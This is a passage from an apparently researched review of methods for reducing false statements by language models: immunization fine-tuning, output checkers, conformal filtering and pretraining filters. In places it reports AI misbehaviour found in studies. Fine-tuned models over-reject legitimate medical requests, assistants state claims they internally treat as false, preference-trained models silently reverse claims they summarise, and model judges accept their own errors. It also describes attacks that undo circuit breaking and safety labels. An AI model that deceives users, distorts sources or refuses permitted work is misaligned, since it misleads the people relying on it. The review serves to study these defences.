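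The size of the transfer is unknown because the results do not include the model's name or its rejection rates before training. The four models in the main experiment originally rejected 41.5–51.0% of false claims across all subjects, so 65.2% is probably an improvement. But some subjects may be easier than others, and if the original model already rejected 60% of the political claims, health training added little. Without true political claims for comparison, even a large increase could mean only that the model had become more likely to reject any claim about politics.

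In a medical experiment, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) found stronger transfer, along with signs of over-rejection. For *When helpfulness backfires*, they asked models to write letters telling patients to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic version because the brand had new side effects. The two are the same drug, so the advice makes no sense. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 300 such requests with good refusals, then tested them on similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set.

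| Model | Rejected, before → after | Rejected with the correct reason, after | Legitimate requests fulfilled, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 100% | 79% | 15 of 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% → 99% | 70% | 12 of 20 |

The refusals also transferred to requests that treated two names for the same singer, writer or place as different. This is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a general behaviour. But one model did not fulfil 5 of the 20 legitimate requests, which included real drug recalls, and the other did not fulfil 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection, partly because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but failing to fulfil a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious problem for a hospital. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed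 despite these failures, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that immunized models don't have the same problem.

### When the vaccine becomes poison

At least two kinds of error can turn immunization into the poisoning that Raza and colleagues warn about. If a fact-checker's verdict is wrong, the model learns to reject a true claim. If a label or correction is missing, the model may learn the false claim as fact. A 1% error rate in the study's vaccine would affect about 16 claims.

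Their 2025 paper argues that correctly labelled falsehoods are safe, and that a model trained on them is less likely to repeat them than one that has never seen them. As experimental evidence that this training is safe, it cites a study of masked images in computer vision, which did not test false statements. The pilot is better evidence, but it tested the model's answers to questions and did not look for other effects of training on the 500 claims.

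*Knowingly Wrong* reports that fine-tuning a model on falsehoods stated as fact can make it misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then tested it on unrelated questions for misalignment, such as malicious answers. Four per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and over 60% were after training on the most absurdly wrong mathematics, although the latter changed its general capability little.

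The damage was greater when the model more strongly disbelieved the answers it was trained to give. This is relevant to immunization because its developers favour clearly discredited claims, many of which a model already treats as false. Choosing such claims makes labelling errors less likely, but may make each missing label more harmful. The comparison is limited because every answer in those training sets was wrong, whereas 16 unlabelled claims would be a tiny part of a vaccine, and nobody has yet measured the effect of so small a share.

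Several controls would test for poisoning and address the other gaps in the evidence. Each version below would start from the same model and train on the same total number of examples.

| Training data | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Truthful pairs only | Do the false claims add anything? |
| Truthful pairs and the corrections, without the false claims | Does the model need to see the falsehood, or only the correct information? |
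| The standard vaccine | How large is the effect under equal conditions? |
| The vaccine, with some truthful pairs replaced by true claims to confirm | Does this prevent over-rejection? |
| The vaccine without labels or corrections | How much harm does the false text do by itself? |
| The vaccine with 1%, 5% or 20% of its labels reversed | How much labelling error can the method tolerate? |

Reversing the labels would also require changing the corrections, because a false claim marked "true" next to a sentence refuting it would test the effect of contradictory data rather than poisoning. Reversing the labels on some true claims would also show how easily a model learns to reject facts.

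Researchers should test every version on the same false claims and an equal number of true ones, matched for subject, length and style. They should report the rejection rates for false and true claims separately for each subject and for the original model, and check whether the corrections are accurate. They should also ask every version the unrelated questions used to detect misalignment.

Testing whether a model has absorbed any of the vaccine's claims would take more than direct questions, because the model may have learned to recite a correction while still using the falsehood elsewhere. Anthropic measures how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by checking whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact after long reasoning or under challenge, and whether its internal vectors represent the fact as they represent genuine knowledge. Researchers could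 run these tests on the vaccine's claims before and after immunization. For the bleach claim, a related task might be to list household products that are safe to drink.

These controls need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on their 300 examples would cost less than $10 in rented computing. The immunization study had about 107 times as many examples, so at the same rate per example, each version would cost roughly $1,000 or less.

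## Checking outputs after they are generated

An immunized model will still write some false claims. An output checker tries to catch them in the finished answer.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a chatbot writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1943." A typical checker has five steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each worded so that it makes sense alone ("Marie Curie died in 1943").
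2. Find evidence on each claim, for example in an encyclopedia.
3. Judge how well the evidence supports the claim, usually as a score between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the score with a threshold.
5. Block the whole answer, edit out the claims that fall below the threshold, or flag them for the user.

Errors can enter at every step. A checker that splits "Some experts believe that vaccines cause autism" may drop the first four words and judge a different claim. A claim can be true even if a search finds nothing, though many checkers treat it as false. Editing can also introduce errors, because the surviving claims have to be turned back into readable text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used GPT-4 for this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. However, a language model may fabricate new claims while it repairs an answer, as Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out in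 *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*.

The judging step doesn't require a large model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that state their confidence in each claim with entailment models, which are much smaller and decide whether one text implies another. On short biographies, with the person's Wikipedia page as evidence, an entailment model with 184 million parameters did at least as well as the language models. Chen and colleagues write that it needs over 100 times less computing than the language model gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates for the two differ by a factor of about 29. Larger language models were not reliably better judges, as results improved with size in the Llama family but got worse in the Qwen3 family.

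Some scorers measure how similar a claim is to the evidence rather than whether the evidence supports it. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) multiply a claim's similarity to a retrieved passage by the passage's similarity to the search query, and take the highest product over all passages. "Marie Curie died in 1943" has almost the same wording as "Marie Curie died in 1934", so the two would probably get nearly equal scores against an encyclopedia entry. Such a score can catch claims that differ greatly from the evidence, but it is poorly suited to catching a wrong date.

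### Where the information about truth comes from

Checkers use four sources of information. The choice of source matters most for falsehoods that the model produces consistently, such as a misconception it learned from many web pages.

| Source | How the checker uses it | Can it catch a falsehood the model holds consistently? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | compares the claim with documents or a database | yes, if the evidence covers the claim and is right |
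| Agreement | has the model answer several times and looks for differences | no |
| Internal states | reads the model's internal vectors or word probabilities | only if they differ from those for facts |
| Trained classifier | applies what it learned from claims labelled true or false | only if its training covered the claim or gave it the relevant knowledge |

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for errors that agreement checks miss. A wrong main answer from the model counts as one if 15 further random samples all mean the same thing.

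A probe of a model's internal states may detect when the model makes a claim that it otherwise treats as false, as the shopping assistants did after training for customer satisfaction. This can work even if the model makes the same claim every time.

A second language model used as a judge is in effect a trained classifier. It can catch a misconception that it doesn't share, but models trained on similar web text probably share many. Outside evidence is the only source in the table that doesn't depend on what a model has learned, although a model usually has to read it. The evidence may repeat the misconception, or it may not exist yet.

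### How accurate checkers are

In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested four open models as judges of whether a text contained a hallucination. They took examples from existing tests and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each. They kept only cases where this made a true statement false or a false one true, and read all 1,950 of them. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the change.

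| Judge | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% → 49.5% | 61.5% → 49.8% | 47.5% → 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% |

Half the examples in these tests were false, so guessing would score 50%. On negated text, the judges scored little better than that and sometimes much worse. They tended to label it false. Mistral-7B correctly labelled 578 of the 600 false examples but only 39 of the 600 true ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help.

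This bias matters for misinformation because corrections often contain a "not", as in "Vaccines do not cause autism". A checker biased against negated sentences could flag the replies that immunization trains models to give. The four judges have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models probably handle negation much better. But a checker has to run on every claim, which gives developers a reason to use small models.

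Scores based on a model's own word probabilities are also weak at detecting false claims. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, compared six of them on long answers about people, landmarks, inventions and other subjects. Their metric was roughly the share of flagged claims that were false, averaged over all levels of strictness. For Mistral-7B's answers, flagging at random scored 0.19 and the best method scored 0.36. For Gemma-3-12B's answers, the figures were 0.14 and 0.24.

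GPT-4o, which labelled the claims in that study, came much closer to human judgement. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of positive cases it found, was 0.898. The comparison covered only 40 claims, and in most of the disagreements GPT-4o had marked a true claim as false.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms if few of the claims are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker correctly classifies 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones. It flags 45 of the 50 false claims, but also 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags are right. It passes 860 claims, of which 5 are false. The second column shows the same calculation with 200 false claims.

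| | 50 of 1,000 claims false | 200 of 1,000 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 45 | 180 |
| True claims flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 69% |
| False claims passed | 5 | 20 |
| True claims passed | 855 | 720 |
| Share of passed claims that are true | 99.4% | 97.3% |

As models improve and false claims become rarer, a larger share of the flags from a checker of fixed accuracy will be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, a checker with Mistral-7B's error rates on negated text would flag 48 of them, along with about 888 of the 950 true claims. About 5% of its flags would be right, no better than flagging claims at random.

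How much these false alarms matter depends on what the checker does with the claims it flags. If it deletes them, factual accuracy in the first example rises from 95% to 99.4%, but users lose a tenth of the true claims. Blocking every answer that contains a flagged claim removes much more true content. An entirely true answer with 20 claims has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the errors are independent), so the checker would block most good long answers. If the checker only shows users the flags, they lose no content, but they may start to ignore the flags when they find that two in three are wrong.

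### Conformal filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal filtering, which sets the threshold so that filtered answers have a proven probability of being free of errors. It works with any scorer but needs a set of answers whose claims someone has already checked.

Take one checked answer, with invented scores:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist | 0.97 | yes |
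| She was born in Warsaw | 0.90 | yes |
| She died in 1943 | 0.72 | no |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.65 | yes |

The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold. To remove every false claim from this answer, the threshold must be at least 0.72, the highest score of any false claim. That also removes the true claim about the Nobel Prizes. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so its threshold is the lowest possible value.

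The developer finds this value for each of n checked answers, sorts the values from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 checked answers and an allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

To see why this works, add a new answer to the 99. It also has a value, the highest score among its false claims, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. With a probability of 90% it takes one of the first 90 places. The threshold is then high enough to remove every false claim in the new answer. In general,

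P(every claim left in the new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two values are equal and rejoining the claims does not change any of them, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 answers, a 90% guarantee therefore means a probability between 90% and 91%.

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the scores, so the guarantee holds even for the random scores that Mohri and Hashimoto included as a baseline, although a filter using them has to delete a great deal to meet a strict target. A filter can therefore have the guarantee even if it can't distinguish a correct date, such as "1934", from a wrong one, such as "1943". Once the labels on the checked answers have determined how strict the filter must be, the number of true claims that survive depends on the scorer.

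Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored a claim by how often it reappeared in five further answers. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, while the filter removed around half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the filter removed about a tenth of the claims.

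### When the guarantee holds

The new questions have to resemble the checked ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a different model. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, particularly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Putting enough such falsehoods into the checked answers brought the share back to the target, but the stricter thresholds left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know in advance roughly how common the falsehoods would be.

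If a labeller marks a false claim as true in the reference labels, the threshold may be too low and the guarantee may fail. Marking a true claim as false can only make the threshold stricter, so the guarantee still holds. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowdworkers. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, each model family labelled its own claims as supported or not, so the guarantee covers the model's verdicts, which may be wrong.

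The guarantee also holds only on average, so a filter can meet its target while doing much worse on some topics. The average also covers all the sets of checked answers a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. With 99 checked answers and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the true success rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The guarantee treats an answer with one false claim among 20 as a complete failure. For some purposes, a limit on the share of false claims would be more useful. This is harder to guarantee because a stricter threshold can increase that share. If only one true claim and one false claim remain in an answer, deleting the true one raises the false share from 50% to 100%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to cases like this. On medical questions, its method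 reportedly controlled the false share more closely than existing methods and kept more of the true claims.

### Why an empty answer counts as a success

If the filter deletes every claim, "every claim left is true" still holds, since nothing false remains. The guarantee depends on this convention, because when every claim in a model's answer is false, the filter can meet the guarantee only by deleting them all.

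High success rates can therefore hide many empty answers. Rehman and Yeh separate the two. If N is the event that at least one claim survives, then

P(all supported) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(all supported, given N).

They applied this to systems that search Wikipedia before answering. With GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, and a 95% target on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the formula gives 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 0.98. This is above the target, but 83 of every 100 answers are empty. The table, calculated from their figures, shows the results for 100 questions at each target.

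| Target | Answer with every claim supported | Answer with an unsupported claim | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target is a good trade-off, since it halves the number of flawed answers and removes only three good ones. Moving from 90% to 95% removes six more flawed answers but also 28 good ones. Across two models and three question sets, between 17% and 60% of answers kept at least one claim at the 95% target.

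The small number of checked answers probably explains some of this loss. Each threshold came from 30 answers, and ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ is 30, so the threshold was the largest of the 30 values. One false claim with a high score could therefore make the filter delete nearly everything. Each question set also had only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh divided in 100 different ways, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

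The answers left after filtering can also be less reliable than the target suggests. An earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), found two set-ups in which only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and testing whether what remains is enough to answer the question. For example, "Marie Curie was a physicist" would pass the filter but fail this test if the question were "When did Marie Curie die?"

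### Adapting the threshold to the question

A single threshold is too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. Rubashevskii and colleagues divide the checked answers into two groups. On one group, they train a small network to predict from the wording of a question how strict the threshold should be. They then divide each score by the prediction for its question and apply the ordinary procedure to the other group. The average guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. The table shows the share of answers without a false claim when the target was 80%.

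| Model and topic | Single threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, films | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% |

Across all eight topics, the average distance from the 80% target fell from 3.60 to 0.87 percentage points for Mistral-7B and from 6.45 to 0.85 for Gemma-3-12B. These are measured results, and the method does not guarantee 80% for any particular topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) shows that a developer who knows the topic of each question can get such a guarantee by setting a separate threshold for each topic. This requires enough checked answers for every topic.

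Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, note that an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions. Their own method adapts to features of the question, such as its difficulty, but guarantees only that the set of answers it returns probably includes at least one correct one. The user still has to work out which answers are correct.

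Adaptive thresholds remove almost as many true claims as a single threshold does. With Mistral-7B, the single threshold removed 82.2% of the true claims and the adaptive one removed 82.0%. With Gemma-3-12B, the losses were 81.3% and 80.7%. A better threshold cannot correct the ranking of a scorer that places many false claims above true ones.

### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. In the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If a filter deletes the equation and keeps the conclusion, that step has no justification. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore introduced a filter that records which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on.

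This makes the loss of content worse, because one low score can cause a whole chain to be removed. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, write that at strict targets, filtering by scores based on agreement removes up to 60% of true claims. The loss could be greater on their 202 mathematics problems, where solutions had an average of 7.3 claims and the filter kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution at a 97% target.

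One method trains a scorer to keep as many true claims as possible after filtering, using up to 30 features of each claim. With a target of 97% error-free solutions, it kept 1.76 claims per problem, 141% more than agreement scores did, but fell just short of the target. At targets from 92% to 95%, it met the target and kept 60–105% more claims than agreement scores did. At 98% and 99%, it rejected every claim. The gains were smaller on a second dataset with shorter chains of reasoning, where agreement scores sometimes kept more claims.

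In one example, all 12 steps of a solution were correct, but the agreement-based filter deleted every one. The solution used a valid method that the model rarely chose, so its steps seldom reappeared in other attempts. The trained scorer kept nine of them. For one of these nine, the score depended most on how the step connected to other steps and how late it came in the solution, neither of which shows that a step is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that their scorer may do less well on solutions that are well structured but wrong.

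They also trained an ordinary classifier to predict which claims were correct, but filtering with its scores kept almost no claims at strict targets. This is probably because the filter's threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claims, and a classifier can be right about most claims while still giving a few false ones very high scores.

Emmenegger and colleagues select whole answers instead of deleting claims from them. Their method samples complete answers, multiplies the scores of the claims in each, and uses only answers whose product exceeds a threshold set on checked examples. One doubtful step lowers the score of the whole answer, so the system tends to choose a different solution instead of returning one with gaps. They report more useful answers than filtering at the same error target on biographies and mathematics problems, especially where claims depended heavily on one another.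 The system can also decline to answer, which again counts as a success.

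## Comparing the defences directly and combining them

Researchers have tested each defence on different models and questions and scored the results in different ways, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which defence works best or how well several would work together.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would apply each defence to a separate copy of the same model and ask every copy the same questions. The questions should include falsehoods that none of the copies were trained on, because an immunized model has an advantage on claims from its own vaccine.

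Comparing the defences at equal cost is harder. A developer pays for fine-tuning once but for an output checker with every answer. If fine-tuning costs $1,000 and a checker costs a tenth of a cent per answer, the checker costs more after a million answers. Filtering pretraining text is cheap, but testing its effect requires training a model from scratch.

The comparison also has to count the true answers that a model loses because of a defence. *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (2026) gives the example of inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal vectors while it runs. This method reportedly improves scores on TruthfulQA, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 56.6% to 48.4%.

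In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five methods that don't alter a model's weights, and counted both kinds of change. They used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and looked at wrong answers to which the model had given an average per-token probability of at least 95%.

| Method | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to admit uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
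| Asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Requiring agreement among several samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrasting the model's middle and late layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Rejecting answers with spread-out word probabilities | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The five methods, none of which retrieves outside information, look about equally weak if judged by errors alone, but the first two also lost many more right answers. The test was severe because it used confident errors, which are the hardest kind for methods that depend on a model's own uncertainty. It included only 324 of these errors, so the small differences in the middle column mean little.

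No published study appears to compare all four families of defence directly on factual accuracy. Surveys such as *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) sort methods by the stage at which they act, but ranking them would take experiments. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, built a system that combines a data filter, preference training, checks on inputs and outputs, and automated attacks to find remaining weaknesses. They measured the filter by the share of scientific articles it removed (0.5%, 21% or 70%, depending on its strictness) and the preference training by how often attacks succeeded (59.7% before, 3.0% after). These figures are not on a common scale, and the system was designed to prevent misuse rather than false statements.

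### Filtering beside later safeguards

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing the defences directly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8–9% of the text. A milder version used a small classifier to decide whether to remove some of those documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

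The researchers applied two alternative safeguards, both kinds of fine-tuning, to the unfiltered model. The first, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal vectors that a model produces for text on an unwanted subject. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal vectors during training.

In ordinary tests, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted knowledge about equally well, with little effect on general knowledge, but they differed under attack. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added later. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text. But a filtered model could still use the missing information if a prompt supplied it, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking made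 this much harder. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, although none resisted an attack that combined further training with supplying the information in the prompt.

This is good evidence for combining defences that fail in different ways, but it does not show that filtering makes a model truthful. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the model to lack certain knowledge. On four-option questions about the missing subject, a perfectly filtered model would have to guess, so it would be wrong 75% of the time. By their measure, filtering therefore succeeds when the model answers those questions less accurately. The filter also removes documents based on their subject, whether or not they are true.

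O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Either can lead a model to make false statements. A developer could in principle remove an invented statistic that appears on a few pages, if someone could find them, but a model's tendency to guess does not come from any particular set of pages.

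The same researchers tried adding false text about the subject late in pretraining to suppress the knowledge further, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the false text often raised their scores on the biology test, perhaps because it taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess better. The false text had no labels or corrections, so this did not test immunization, but it shows that planted falsehoods can have unintended effects.

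### Safety labels in the pretraining text

A model may also work out what a filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* by training small models on the effects of drugs in an invented medical world. Statements counted as harmful only if they named a drug in answer to a question about what would cause a given injury. The researchers removed all such statements, but a model that had read that a drug causes heart failure could sometimes still name the drug when asked what would cause heart failure. When an attacker wrote the first word of the reply, the model trained on filtered data gave a harmful answer 31% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought this rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

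Li and colleagues' own method uses a small classifier to label each passage of the training text "safe" or "unsafe", and inserts the label after the passage. The model learns to produce these labels as it writes and to stop after an "unsafe" one. In the invented world, adding labels to the filtered text reduced harmful answers from 31% to 8%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on real web text. A model given the labels only in fine-tuning recognised 80% of unsafe answers, while one given them in both pretraining and fine-tuning recognised 91%, with slightly more false alarms. The second model also remained much better at recognising unsafe answers after an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful examples. This protection depended on the developer controlling the fine-tuning and how the model ran. Without that control, the success rate of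 such attacks rose from 7% to 79.5%.

The labels concern safety, so a sentence with the wrong date for Curie's death would count as safe. A factual version would need true-or-false labels for hundreds of millions of passages, many of which contain several claims. Li and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining can teach a model to judge its own text, but the researchers did not test whether pretraining could teach it to judge truth.

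### When defences have conflicting goals

Training a model to avoid harmful or false content can make it misreport what a document contains. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accepted and the other contradicted that claim. The models summarised each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate note of disagreement.

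All 22 model versions summarised documents they disagreed with less faithfully than documents they agreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap: it faithfully summarised 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. In three models whose developers had published intermediate versions, the gap grew sharply during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training.

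| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The errors also became harder to notice. The larger Tülu model reversed unwelcome claims about subjects such as health and social bias without warning in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after.

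Zahraei and colleagues think the preference data taught models to avoid repeating such claims, even in a summary. When they rebuilt the data to mark faithful summaries as the preferred responses and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Safety examples explain only part of the problem, since removing them from both fine-tuning stages improved faithfulness on safety subjects by 7.5 points but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

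An accurate summary is faithful to its source, even where the source is wrong. A checker that compares claims with a medical database might pass a summary that silently corrects its document and flag a faithful one, so a checker for summaries needs the original document as evidence. Immunization could make silent corrections more likely because it trains a model to answer false claims with corrections, though Raza and colleagues did not test summaries.

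The artificial documents probably make silent reversals look more common than they are. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37–46% of the time when asked directly. But they mostly softened the claims, and reversed them in only 2 of 4,592 responses.

### Layers that miss the same errors

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and further training cuts that number to 50. The developer then adds a checker that caught 80% of false answers in earlier tests. If it does as well here, it catches 40 and lets 10 through. But if the checker also accepts many of the remaining false answers, it may catch only 20 of the 50 (40%) and let 30 through.

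The calculation is

share of falsehoods that get through = share that survive training × share of those that the checker misses.

A 20% miss rate gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and a 60% miss rate gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The developer has to measure the miss rate on the trained model's own errors, because a rate from another test may be much too low.

The table assumes that the checker would have caught 80 of the original 100 falsehoods.

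| What training does | False answers left | Checker catches | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Removes falsehoods regardless of whether the checker would catch them | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Removes only falsehoods that the checker would catch | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Also makes some of the rest harder to catch | 50 | 40% | 30 |

In the third row, the training does not change the number of false answers that reach users. This could easily happen if the developer used the same checker to reward the model during training, because the training would remove the errors the checker could already detect. In the last row, the developer would have done better with the checker alone.

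Fine-tuning can make errors harder to catch in this way. Huang and colleagues tested a checker that treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of error. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the checker rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 78% of the time for base models, but only 51% of the time for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, where guessing would score 50%. In another test, they asked the smaller Tülu 3 model 22,267 questions at different stages of its training and counted the answers it gave with at least 95% confidence. The last column is calculated from their figures.

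| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Rewards for verifiably correct answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Correct answers also became more confident, but confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that the effect on agreement varies greatly between models. When asked each question ten times, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B gave answers with essentially the same meaning every time for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for its base model. The figure for Tülu 3 was 0.5%. An agreement check that works on one model may therefore be nearly useless on another.

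A second language model can be a better checker if it makes different errors, but models trained on much of the same web text probably share many misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different developers. When one model acted as judge, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted the errors it shared with them.

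Kim and colleagues did not measure shared training data directly, and models could also agree because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a developer who uses one model to check another faces the same problem whatever the cause. Using a model to check itself is even riskier. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though they were not told which model had written each answer.

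*Too Consistent to Detect* provides more encouraging evidence. Among questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from another developer, consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the 60% figure because that figure leaves out questions that either model got right. The low overlap does not prove that the second model would reject the other errors if it saw them. But adding information from a second model's internal vectors improved error detection, and the results suggest choosing a larger model from a different family.

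Overlap may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models often contradict themselves, which helps a checker spot their errors, while stronger models make mistakes within coherent arguments.

### The order of stages

Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so immunization would normally come first. Preference training could then weaken the model's habit of correcting users, because raters often prefer agreement. If immunization came last, it could weaken the helpfulness the model had learned. Raza and colleagues leave the order to future work.

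Preference training can reduce factual accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO often made models hallucinate more, raising the rate from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B and from 9.8% to 14.2% in Gemma-2-2B. A version of DPO that takes factual accuracy into account lowered the rate in all seven models tested, for example from 29.0% to 15.4% in Llama-3-8B. What the preference stage rewards therefore seems to matter more than its late place in training. These experiments did not begin with immunized models, so they do not show how much of the immunization would survive preference training.

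Several studies have followed safety training, rather than factual training, through later stages:

- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining text included positive accounts of AI stayed better aligned than others after identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
- In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), placing safety text at the very end of pretraining did not make a model refuse more requests after supervised fine-tuning, but more of its refusals survived DPO. The model also refused more harmless requests.
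- *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting in the middle of pretraining gave the safest results when the model generated text in the ordinary way. Starting at the beginning worked better with a special method of choosing outputs.
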